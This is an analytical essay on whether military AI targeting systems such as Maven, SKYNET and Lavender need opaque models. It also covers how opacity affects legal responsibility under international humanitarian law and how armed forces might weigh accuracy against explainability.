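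For the second group, much depends on how easy the explanation is to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations kept people from accepting wrong advice only if they made checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch of snow is not part of a wolf, but most people won't do the arithmetic needed to check a price against eight coefficients.

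## Do complex military tasks force the use of opaque models?

Some military tasks currently need opaque models, but this depends more on the kind of data than on how complex the task is. No fully readable model recognises tanks in satellite photographs nearly as well as a deep neural network. A readable model may well, however, score people from their phone records about as accurately as an opaque one.

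### From the battlefield to the black box

Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* that the needs of war lead armed forces to use opaque models. They start with two reasons to automate. The first is speed. Militaries describe a decision as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and each side tries to complete the loop faster than its enemy. Once one side automates a step, the other has to follow or fall behind. The second is that remote control needs a communication link, which an enemy can jam and which may not work underwater or underground.

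They sort the tasks that a military can automate into five areas, using an earlier framework by Vincent Boulanin:

| Task area | Example |
|---|---|
| Mobility | Steering a vehicle around rubble |
| Health | Returning to base when fuel runs low |
| Interoperability | Sharing positions with other drones |
| Intelligence | Picking out vehicles in hours of video |
| Force | Identifying a target and firing at it |

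Concerns about automation usually centre on intelligence and force. How hard a task is also depends on where the system has to do it, and Kwik and Van Engers describe environments along three dimensions from a standard AI textbook:

- **Certainty** is how much of the situation the sensors reveal, and whether an action always has the same result. A wall may hide the people inside a building.
- **Population** covers the other people and machines present. A city street may contain allied soldiers, civilians, and enemies who are trying to deceive the system.
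- **Dynamicity** is whether things can change while the program is still calculating. A bus may pull up beside the target.

Battlefields tend to be difficult in all three ways. Israel's Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, drove itself only along the Gaza border, which was well mapped and fairly static.

Kwik and Van Engers argue that programmers can't write rules for such places in advance because they can't foresee every situation or every change in the enemy's behaviour. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into words. The system therefore has to learn from data, and learned models are often too intricate for people to follow. They conclude that more opaque models are "often necessary to improve performance or even make performance possible".

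They claim only that this is "often" true, and they recommend building interpretable models from the start where necessary. They also write mainly about robots, so their argument may not apply to software that only recommends targets to people.

### Testing the steps

The need for speed is a reason to automate military tasks, but it doesn't justify using an opaque model. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the US military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 operations against Iran. It had help from the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines about 179 data feeds. Adding language models raised the number of targets the platform could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000 (GZERO Media, 2026). But a short rule list runs faster than a neural network, and most early military automation followed clear rules.

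The risk of losing communications doesn't always make autonomy necessary either. Many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that nobody expects these cables to work in an invasion of Taiwan.

Commanders also have some control over how difficult the environment is. Manson describes an idea for a war in the Pacific in which US forces would treat everything in one area of sea as hostile, on the theory that civilian ships had had time to leave. The algorithm would then only have to detect that something was there, which is much easier than telling a destroyer from a ferry, but people on a ferry that hadn't left could be attacked.

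The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model will be opaque because it learns from data. Kwik and Van Engers contrast rules that programmers write, which people can follow, with machine learning, which they often can't. But CORELS learns rule lists from data and explainable boosting machines learn curves from data, and people can follow both. Kwik and Van Engers also point out that nobody can visualise a function of 17 variables. That is true if the variables can interact in any way, but a generalized additive model with 17 inputs consists of 17 curves that anyone can draw. The argument also has to assume that the available inputs mean nothing to a person until an opaque network has processed them, which is true of pixels but not of most records.

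### Recognising objects

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, at first to find objects in drone video using computer vision. Like other image recognition, this still requires a deep network whose workings nobody can interpret, so Kwik and Van Engers are right about such tasks for now. An armed force could still ask for a design that shows which part of an object determined its label, since the best such designs lose little accuracy.

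### Scoring people and places

Other military software works from tables of records. Each row describes a person or a building, with details such as journeys and contacts, and the model estimates whether the person belongs to an armed group or the building is a military target. The records don't show for certain who is a member, because a journalist and a militant's courier may make the same journeys. The data are therefore noisy, like the data used to predict reoffending, and on noisy tabular data readable models are usually nearly as accurate as opaque ones. This suggests that readable models would also do well on military records, but the published benchmarks don't cover targeting data, and a network of contacts may contain patterns that ordinary tables lack.

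The best-documented example is a US National Security Agency project to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides from June 2012. The analysts had phone records for about 55 million phones, 80 features describing how people used them and travelled, and seven known couriers. They held out each courier in turn, trained on the rest, and assumed that randomly chosen phones did not belong to couriers. They then measured how many of those phones a model would wrongly flag if it was allowed to miss half the couriers:

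| Model | Training examples of couriers | False alarms, % |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | Known couriers | 20 |
| Random forest | Known couriers | 0.18 |
| Random forest | Known couriers, plus phones from intelligence reports | 0.008 |

The slides show only that a random forest beat one very crude alternative by a wide margin. That alternative, a centroid model, averages the known couriers and flags phones close to that average. The slides give no results for a scorecard, a rule list or an additive model. With seven couriers, the result also depends on whether a model finds three or four particular people.

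The low percentages still produce many false alarms when applied to a whole country. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that 0.18% of 55 million phones is about 99,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.008% would produce 4,400. At that rate, if there were 100 undiscovered couriers and the model found half of them, only about one flagged phone in ninety would belong to a courier. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to a man who worked for Al Jazeera.

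The statistician Patrick Ball called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the model, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. But SC Magazine reports that Ball considers random forests a good algorithm. He objected to the training, and a different type of model wouldn't have fixed that flaw. The slides don't show whether the scores ever led to a strike, and the public doesn't know whether the agency later refined or dropped the project.

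### What is known about Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli military has reportedly used a system called Lavender to score people and another, The Gospel, to list buildings to attack. The military has acknowledged a tool like Lavender only in general terms, as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists' unnamed sources and from a few talks and writings by Israeli officers.

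Human Rights Watch (2024) draws on a February 2023 presentation by an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, about a tool that it believes is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. The military labels the militants it knows about, leaves everyone else unlabelled, and trains a model to find people who resemble the first group. If every militant has the same chance $c$ of already being known, then for people with a given record $x$,

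$$P(\text{known militant} \mid x) = c \times P(\text{militant} \mid x).$$

If 3% of the people with a given record are known militants and $c$ is 0.2, then 15% of the people with that record are militants. But the military can't calculate $c$ without knowing how many militants it has missed, and $c$ is unlikely to be the same for everyone. Militants who use their phones a lot are probably easier to discover, so the model would learn to rate heavy phone users as more likely to be militants. A readable model trained this way would have the same bias, though people might notice it sooner.

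According to intelligence sources quoted in Fortune (2024), Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers, and the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics of known militants they matched. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites newspapers' sources for a figure of 37,000 potential targets, but notes that outsiders do not know the search parameters. Sources in the original +972 Magazine investigation, quoted by Longreads (2024), put the error rate at about 10%. If both figures are right and describe the same list, it included about 3,700 people whom the military itself would count as mistakes.

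None of this shows what type of model Lavender is. If it really counts matching characteristics, it may be a simple scorecard, which is among the most readable types of model. If the score comes from boosted trees or a neural network, it is opaque. Human Rights Watch calls the data and criteria behind the ratings "technically impossible to scrutinize", but that doesn't settle the question, because outsiders can't scrutinise a secret scorecard either. Even if Lavender is opaque, that wouldn't show that the task required an opaque model. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that black-box models "may (but also may not)" perform better. Even less is known about The Gospel, although Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same kind of learning.

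Lavender therefore isn't evidence that scoring people requires an opaque model. It also shows that the type of model may matter little in practice, since a readable model helps only if officers look at its reasoning. According to +972's sources, officers didn't have to check why the system had picked someone, and often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

### When the war doesn't look like the training data

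Military recognition systems often do much worse in the field than where their developers trained them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Manson says that algorithms that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and detection scores dropped to 10–30%. Scores recovered after the companies retrained the algorithms on new images, including some of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, but retraining took time, and speed matters most in the opening days of a war.

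Even a small change between training and use can make a model unreliable. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then tested it on images of several missiles from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence estimate was 90%. An operator who saw only that estimate would not have known that the program was usually wrong.

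More data would help, but combat data are hard to get. A driverless car company can photograph pedestrians from every angle, while an air force has few pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Maven's team found years of drone video that it couldn't use. It then asked service members to label images, and some became so frustrated that they wrote swear words on the images.

This weakens the case for accepting opacity in return for accuracy. Suppose an opaque model scores two points higher on a benchmark than a more transparent one. Since a change of scenery can lower a model's score by fifty points, that lead is a poor guide to which model will do better in the next war. The more transparent model would not necessarily hold up better, since it would have learned from the same images. But if it shows which part of the image it relies on, a tester can see that it depends on the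 sand around the tank and expect it to do worse in snow.

Accurate detection is also only a means to an end. Supporters of military AI often argue that it will spare civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for signs of this in Maven's early use in Somalia, and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, but the claimed benefit has no support in the only place where anyone has publicly checked for it.

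### Enemies who adapt

The people a military scores behave differently once a war starts. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200 says that repeatedly changing phones could raise a person's suspicion score. Suppose that in peacetime 20% of militants and 2% of civilians have recently changed phones. A new phone then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by ten. During a bombardment, people lose their phones, flee and borrow relatives' phones, so the figure might be 40% for both groups. A new phone would then no longer help distinguish militants from civilians, but a model trained in peacetime would still raise a person's score for having one.

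Anyone reading a scorecard could see that it gives points for a new phone and remove them. With an opaque model, somebody would first have to suspect that a new phone raises the score, then design a test to check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use.

Militants may also learn what raises their scores and avoid it. A readable model would be easier to evade if it leaked, which is a reason not to use one, but a military can keep a scorecard as secret as a neural network. Kwik and Van Engers mention two other defences, adding randomness to the system's behaviour and letting it keep learning in the field. Both make the system harder to predict, for its own users as well as the enemy.

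### Readable parts, opaque whole

A military system usually contains several models, and Kwik and Van Engers point out that it can be opaque as a whole even if each model is interpretable. For example, a drone might fly a steeper approach when fuel is low, classify vehicles by their outline, and alert the operator when its confidence is above 85%. Each rule is sensible, but low fuel changes the camera angle, so the outlines no longer match the training images. The classifier then makes errors without its confidence falling, much as in the Air Force test. An engineer who checked each rule separately could approve them all, because the fault lies in how they combine. An investigator who looked only at the targeting software would miss that low fuel led to the error.

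One response is to confine the opaque models to certain parts of the system. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, sketch a targeting system in which neural networks may interpret the sensors and predict the results of an attack, while explicit rules carry out the legal tests. For example, the system may consider an attack only if

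$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p,$$

where $IH$ is the expected harm to civilians, $MA$ the expected military advantage and $p$ a fixed limit. If $p$ is 0.5 and the advantage is 10, the system allows an attack with an expected harm of 4 and rejects one with an expected harm of 6. Anybody can check that arithmetic. But the 4 comes from models that may be opaque, and if the true figure was 6, the readable rule has approved an attack that it should have stopped.

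The explicit rules are still worth having, because people can find mistakes in them. Another rule in the same paper is supposed to pick the target whose attack would harm fewer civilians when two targets offer a similar advantage. As printed, it selects the second target whenever the two advantages are not similar, however many civilians would die. A careful reader can quickly find and correct this mistake, which nobody could do if it were spread across the weights of a neural network.

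## How does an opaque model affect legal responsibility for an unlawful attack?

An opaque model makes it harder to convict an individual of a war crime, because a conviction usually depends on what that person knew or intended, and people who can't understand a model may not know what it will do. Opacity is a much weaker excuse for a commander who knew how often the model was wrong, or for the state whose forces carried out the attack. The strength of the excuse also depends on whether anyone could have avoided the opacity.

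### Rules that depend on expectations

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Four of its rules matter most here:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at military targets |
| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage |
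| Precautions in attack | Take all feasible steps to verify the target and minimise civilian harm |
| Weapons review | Before adopting a weapon, check whether the law would prohibit its use |

The duty of review comes from Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty binds states that never joined the protocol, but no state may use a weapon that can't distinguish civilian from military targets.

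Kwik and Van Engers point out that these rules depend heavily on foresight. The protocol's test of proportionality compares the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" with the "anticipated" advantage. An attack can therefore kill civilians without being unlawful, and attackers don't break the law if they acted in good faith on a reasonable but mistaken expectation. But they must consider the information available to them, including how reliable their weapons are. These duties fall on people. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war, which says that the law imposes no obligations on the weapons themselves.

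An invented incident helps show where opacity matters. An army fits a drone with an image classifier that marks rocket launchers. In tests, it marked 90% of launchers, but also 0.5% of civilian lorries (10 of 2,000). On a country road, it marks a lorry that is carrying drainage pipes. A commander approves the attack, and a missile kills the driver and three passengers.

### Review before adoption

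Reviewers can often judge a weapon by its performance, without knowing how it works. For example, the tribunal in The Hague that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars regarded the M-87 Orkan, a rocket fired at Zagreb, as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in the city. Reviewers can make that judgment from where the rockets land.

A classifier is harder to judge because its mistakes may cluster in a few kinds of case. Suppose only 12 of the test lorries carried pipes, and the classifier marked none of them. If it really marks a share $p$ of such lorries, the chance of getting $n$ clean results is

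$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 12$, this probability is 28%, so the tests could easily have missed a serious fault. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, the army would have to test about 300 lorries with pipes and see no mistakes.

It could do that only if somebody thought of pipes. With a readable classifier, reviewers could have seen that it looked for long parallel tubes and then asked what else has them. Reviewers may also approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it near building sites, but they can write conditions only for weaknesses they know about.

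Kwik and Van Engers cite the view that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any image classifier. They accept that no weapon is perfectly accurate and urge states to consider what standard of reliability opaque AI should meet. They conclude that using a fully opaque system is arguably incompatible with IHL. That conclusion seems too strong for a system that a state has tested thoroughly in the conditions where it will be used, because good test results can support a reasonable expectation of how the system will behave, even without an explanation of how it works.

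Outsiders can rarely check whether such testing took place. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that no government has published its legal review of a cyber weapon that uses AI.

### The commander's decision

Suppose 400 civilian lorries and two launchers use the road each day. On average, the classifier will wrongly mark 2 of the lorries (0.5%) and correctly mark 1.8 launchers, so slightly more than half of the marked vehicles are civilian. A commander who hears only the 0.5% figure may conclude that a marked vehicle is almost certainly a launcher. The commander can avoid this mistake by using the test results and a rough count of traffic, without understanding the model.

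Given those figures, attacking without a second look would be hard to defend if one was feasible. The error also distorts the assessment of proportionality, because a commander who mistakes the lorry for a launcher wrongly expects a military gain and no civilian deaths.

A commander using an opaque model cannot tell when a particular target recommendation deserves less trust than most. Lawyers disagree about how much that matters. Scott Sullivan argues in an article for the Lieber Institute that it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. Kwik and Van Engers think it is unrealistic to expect commanders to analyse a model when lives are at stake. They say a commander needs a reasonable idea of how the system will behave in the situation at hand, and that designers and reviewers should work this out beforehand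 and tell the commander.

In the lorry example, Kwik and Van Engers seem right, because the commander can verify the target without the model. A second drone flying lower might have shown the pipes. Sullivan's argument is stronger when no such check exists. If a system gives a man a high score from his phone records, looking at him from the air won't reveal whether the score is right.

Commanders can be unaware of a system's weaknesses even when it is not a modern black box. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. According to Kwik and Van Engers, a main cause was that its designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators didn't know about them either.

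### The investigation

States have to prevent violations from happening again and prosecute the most serious ones, so investigators need to find out what went wrong. If the classifier were a short list of rules, they could look up which rule the lorry had met. With a neural network they have to experiment, for example by running the saved image through the same version of the classifier, then painting out the pipes and running it again. If the classifier no longer marks the lorry, the pipes probably contributed to the mistake. Investigators can then try other loads and camera angles, and test whether a correction works.

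Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, distinguishes two kinds of black box. Nobody can work out how a strong black box reached its decision, even afterwards, while experiments on a weak one can give a rough ranking of how much each input affected its output. By this definition, any classifier that investigators can rerun is probably a weak black box at worst. It becomes a strong one in practice if the images it classified were destroyed with the drone carrying them, or if it kept learning after the attack and nobody saved the old version. A state can prevent most such losses by keeping good records.

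Some causes may remain unclear even with complete records. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, observes that a court order can deal with secrecy and experts can deal with complexity, but that some systems may be opaque in a way neither can fix. Several causes may also have combined. Perhaps the classifier made the mistake only because the pipes lay under the kind of tarpaulin the enemy had started using to hide launchers. The enemy would then have contributed to the lorry driver's death without intending it or being able to foresee it.

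### What the commander knew

Criminal guilt depends on what was in the commander's mind, which experiments on the classifier can't show. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge includes awareness that a circumstance exists, for example that the people in a lorry are civilians.

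A commander who honestly believed that the lorry was a launcher did not have that awareness. The same would be true if the classifier had been a four-line rule list that the commander had never read. A readable model makes it easier to prove that someone knew about a fault, but doesn't prove it by itself.

The commander who had worked out that half of the marked vehicles were civilian is in a different position. That person knew of a large risk, though in a single attack it was still uncertain that civilians would die. If the commander approved ten such attacks without further checks, the chance that all ten would hit launchers was

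$$\left(\frac{1.8}{3.8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.0006.$$

A prosecutor could argue that civilian deaths were then bound to occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would probably reply that the court has to judge each attack separately.

Some courts accept a lower standard called *dolus eventualis*, which requires that the person was aware of a risk and accepted it. According to the Case Matrix Network, trial judges at the Yugoslav tribunal accepted this kind of recklessness for killings, but not gross negligence. The position at the ICC is less favourable to prosecutors. *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009) reports that ICC judges read the lower standard into Article 30 in the Lubanga case in 2007 but declined to rely on it in the Katanga case in 2008. The Case Matrix Network says Article 30 doesn't include recklessness.

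Kwik and Van Engers argue that even the lower standard is not met if the user operates "in complete obscurity". But armies that test their weapons are seldom in that position. A commander who has seen the false-alarm rate is aware of a risk, even if nobody can explain the false alarms.

Another possible route is command responsibility, which makes commanders answerable for crimes by their forces that they failed to prevent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes. But Malik and colleagues point out that the Yugoslav tribunal's appeals judges rejected a negligence standard under their own statute in the Blaškić case. A superior had to have information that gave notice of offences, and "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. A fast autonomous system may give no such notice before it does harm.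 A commander's claim to have had no notice is weaker after one accident, since commanders who have read the report on the lorry know about the problem with pipes. More fundamentally, command responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate, and a classifier can't commit one.

### The trader who wanted a decoy

Lawyers who worry about opaque AI and intent often cite an American commodity trading case. In 2011 Michael Coscia commissioned two programs that traded in fractions of a second. A program placed a small order to sell slightly above the market price, then large orders to buy at rising prices. The large orders made demand look high, so the price rose and the small order sold. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the same in reverse to buy back cheaply. This is spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade happens.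 Coscia made $1.4 million in about ten weeks and received a three-year prison sentence.

The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy and pump the market. Bathaee writes that the conviction was based on this testimony and doubts that prosecutors will have similar evidence in most cases. Kwik and Van Engers reach the same conclusion about weapons.

However, the appeal judges relied on more than the testimony. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), they list six pieces of evidence, only two of which came from the programmer, and say that no single piece necessarily establishes spoofing. The other four were trading statistics, including these:

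| | Coscia's large orders, % | Comparison, % |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago exchange | 0.08 | 35.61 (his small orders) |
| Open for more than one second | 0.57 | 65 (large orders of other high-frequency traders) |

Investigators could have collected the same statistics if the program had been a neural network. The statistics were good evidence of Coscia's intent because he had specified the rules that produced them. If he had told a network only to maximise profit, and it had discovered spoofing by itself, the same statistics would not have shown that he intended it. They would start to count against him once he had seen the pattern and kept the network running.

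An army is unlikely to ask for a classifier that hits civilian lorries, but it does decide how confident the classifier must be before it marks a vehicle as a target, and whether a person then checks. If a commander saw the test results and ordered a lower confidence threshold to get more targets, that order would be evidence of the risk to civilians the commander was willing to take, even if nobody could explain why the classifier marked a particular vehicle.

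### Ignorance as a shield

If guilt depends on what people knew, they may prefer not to understand the systems they design or use. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity could shield users and designers "by maintaining their ignorance". Bathaee gives the example of an imaginary trading system that is told to make money and given access to a Twitter account. It learns to repost news stories, some of them false, before and after it trades, and a share price collapses. Its designer can truthfully say that he never planned this. Bathaee fears that the law would fail to deal with the offences that carry the highest penalties, because they usually require intent.

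Bathaee proposes a sliding scale for liability. When AI only assists a human decision, courts could largely keep the present tests of intent. When it acts by itself, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users set, and how closely they watched it. An owner who let a black box run unsupervised could then be liable without having foreseen what it did. The proposal is for a reform of American law, and the International Criminal Court couldn't adopt it without departing from Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

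IHL limits how far an attacker can benefit from ignorance, because it requires attackers to take feasible precautions and use the information available. An army that avoids testing its classifier on unusual lorries, so that nobody learns how pipes affect its results, has arguably broken those duties before it attacks anyone. Ignorance therefore mainly protects individuals in a criminal court.

### Who caused the deaths?

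Opacity is also said to break the chain of causation. Kwik and Van Engers explain that a person who launches a missile still causes the damage if a gust of wind blows it into an apartment block, provided that a reasonable person could have foreseen such a result. But if nobody knows why a classifier failed, a court may hesitate to blame the user.

But foreseeing a result doesn't require foreseeing how it will come about. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, so a deployer can't use an AI agent's unpredictability to deny that harm was foreseeable. One case they cite is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The boy won because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly,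 the army's tests had shown that the classifier sometimes marks civilian lorries, so the harm was foreseeable even if nobody predicted that pipes would cause the error. These principles govern compensation, however, and a criminal court may require more.

Opacity causes more trouble when investigators try to divide the blame. The people who collected the training images, the engineers, the reviewers and the officer who set the threshold may all have contributed. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, considers causation spread this widely the main difficulty for compensation law. A readable model would help because it might show that the fault lay in the images rather than the threshold.

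### Could someone have avoided the opacity?

If the task required an opaque model, a defendant can reasonably argue that nobody could have foreseen the error that led to the unlawful attack. This defence is weaker if an equally accurate interpretable model was available, because whoever chose the opaque model gave up a chance to foresee the error.

This argument has some basis in existing law, because the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapons as well as their use. A critic would have to show that the alternative existed at the time, or that a competent team could have built it, and that the army could feasibly have used it. The alternative would also have to have made the attack less likely, which transparency may not do. In one study, people who could see a pricing model's formula corrected its absurd estimate less than people who couldn't.

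The argument is fairly weak in the case of the lorry, because no fully readable classifier recognises vehicles nearly as well as a deep network. The army could still have chosen a design that shows which part of a vehicle led the system to mark it. That design would probably have been slightly less accurate, but reviewers might then have noticed the tubes. The argument is stronger for systems that score people from tables of records, where readable models often do about as well as opaque ones. An army that used boosted trees for this without trying a scorecard or an additive model should have to explain why.

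Commanders in the field use the systems they are given, so they usually don't owe that explanation. Developers and procurement officials chose the model, perhaps years earlier, so avoidable opacity shifts responsibility towards them and the state. Salmanowitz expects that if explanations show officers how a system decides before they delegate a task to it, investigators can trace its failures back to whoever delegated the task.

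Kim warns that describing AI as "unexplainable" and "unpredictable" can mislead people who assess whether liability rules are adequate. The same could happen in war. A lawyer who assumes that complex military tasks require opaque models has accepted part of the legal defence before examining the system. Even if a task did require an opaque model, that would justify only the choice of model, not an attack based solely on its output.

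People can be blamed for relying on a system they know is unreliable, even if they don't know why it fails. A driver who knows that the brakes fail one time in fifty is at fault even without understanding hydraulics. This principle probably covers many real cases. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, and officers knew its error rate but barely checked its targets, their responsibility hardly depends on whether it is a scorecard or a neural network. The type of model matters more for faults that an overall error rate hides, like the one with the pipes.

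### Human soldiers are opaque too

Nobody can inspect a soldier's brain, and soldiers don't always explain themselves honestly. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, cites research suggesting that up to 45% of US soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The entry suggests that autonomous weapons' decisions may be more transparent than soldiers' decisions.

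An attack can be lawful even if nobody can fully explain the decision behind it. After an attack, a court can question a soldier, compare the answers with messages and other witnesses' accounts, and punish the soldier if the evidence is strong enough. A scout who carelessly reported a lorry as a launcher could face discipline even if the commander reasonably believed the report. When a classifier replaces the scout, there is no scout to question or discipline. An interpretable classifier can't be punished either, but it may help investigators find the person who made the mistake.

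### When the state has to answer

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual had criminal intent. Malik and colleagues point to Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility, which treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own. An army is such an organ, so its attack counts as the state's conduct whether a scout or a classifier picked the target. They warn lawyers against using Article 8, which concerns people outside the state's organs and requires strict proof that the state controlled the operation.

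The state must also have broken an obligation, however. Opacity matters here too, because whether an attack was disproportionate, or the precautions were inadequate, depends on what the attackers could reasonably have expected. If the error was unforeseeable, the state can also make that argument. But it may still have failed in its own duties if it skipped the review, tested the model on too few kinds of lorry, or never told its commanders the results.

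The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state, rather than an individual, answer for harm that autonomous weapons cause. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. If such a rule applied regardless of fault, the driver's family would need to prove only that the state's weapon had killed him, and the state would be liable even if it did not understand its own classifier.

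Bathaee objects to strict liability (liability without fault) for AI, because people who can't foresee what a system will do can't take the precautions that such liability is meant to encourage. This objection is weak for an army, which can test more, restrict where the classifier operates, or send a second drone without having to predict any particular error. Kwik and Van Engers note that other writers reject strict liability in a military context on legal, philosophical and economic grounds. Compensation under strict liability also wouldn't fulfil the separate duty to prosecute the gravest violations, because a court must still find that a person had the required knowledge and intent.

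## Must armed forces prefer the more accurate model or the more explainable one?

No treaty requires armed forces to prefer either the more accurate model or the more explainable one. The most specific proposal is in *Performance or Explainability?* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2023), which argues that IHL sets a minimum for both performance and explainability. It proposes that a state choose the best-performing model among those that meet both minimums. Some other writers give explainability more weight, and others give it much less.

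### A minimum of both, then performance

Kwik and Van Engers argue that IHL requires both accuracy and explainability, but that in practice improving one may reduce the other. They find it unclear how states should handle this conflict under the law, so they derive four tenets from IHL principles and turn them into a general guideline for choosing a model. The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law in The Hague, mentions the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians among the principles they interpret.

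Principles like these might lead to the rule as follows. A weapon that hits the wrong things too often is indiscriminate however well people understand it, so it must meet a minimum standard of performance. People who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't judge whether an attack with it would be lawful, so it must also meet a minimum standard of explainability. Above both minimums, a more accurate model may spare civilians directly, while a more explainable one helps them only indirectly.

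In symbols, the rule is to choose the model $m$ with the highest performance $P(m)$ among those for which

$$P(m) \ge P_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad X(m) \ge X_{\min},$$

where $X(m)$ is the model's explainability. Here is an invented example in which the minimums are 90% for performance and 3 out of 5 for explainability:

| Model | Performance, % | Explainability, out of 5 | Meets both minimums |
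|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 1 | No |
| B | 94 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 91 | 5 | Yes |

The rule selects model B. Model A is the most accurate but too hard to explain, and model C is easier to explain than necessary but less accurate than B.

Giving each quality a weight and adding them up would lead to a different choice. Suppose a point of explainability is worth $w$ percentage points of performance. A has the highest total if $w$ is below 1.5, and C does if $w$ is above 1.5. At 1.5, all three models tie at 98.5. No weight makes B the sole winner, so the rule selects B only because of where the minimums are set. The rule would select C if the explainability minimum were 4, and A if it were 1. If the performance minimum were 95%, no model would qualify, and the army would have to build a better one or do without.

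### Who sets the minimums?

IHL contains no such numbers, so in practice each state sets its own when it reviews a weapon. A state that wants model A can decide that an explainability of 1 is enough, and outsiders will rarely find out.

There is no agreed scale for explainability. An engineer might give a model a score of 3 because it produces a heat map with each output, even though officers learn nothing from the heat map. A state could avoid this problem by defining the minimum as something people must be able to do. For example, it might require trained operators to predict correctly, in nine cases out of ten, whether the system will mark a vehicle as a target. Testers could check whether a model meets this requirement, and an opaque model might meet it.

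Performance is easier to measure, but a single percentage can hide what matters most to the law. Suppose testers run models B and C on 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, with these invented results:

| Model | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles marked as targets | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 90 |

Model B is right 94% of the time and model C 91%, but B wrongly marks civilian vehicles as targets five times as often. If performance comes first because the law protects civilians, the measure of performance has to give more weight to mistakes that endanger them, and C may perform better by that measure.

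In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood 2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood assumes that states acting in good faith will accept more missed targets in return for fewer false ones. He bases this on Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

A model also has to meet any minimum level of performance in the places where the army will use it. New surroundings, like those that made Maven's algorithms fail in the Philippines, can push its performance far below that level. Explanations can help reviewers predict such a drop. Explainability is therefore partly a way to check whether a model will perform as well in use as it did in testing, which makes it harder to rank accuracy and explainability separately.

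### When there is little to trade

Kwik and Van Engers assume that accuracy and explainability conflict, but their rule also works without a conflict. If somebody built a model D with 97% performance and an explainability of 5, the rule would select it and there would be no trade-off to make. Building such a model is more realistic for software that scores people from tables of records than for software that recognises vehicles in photographs.

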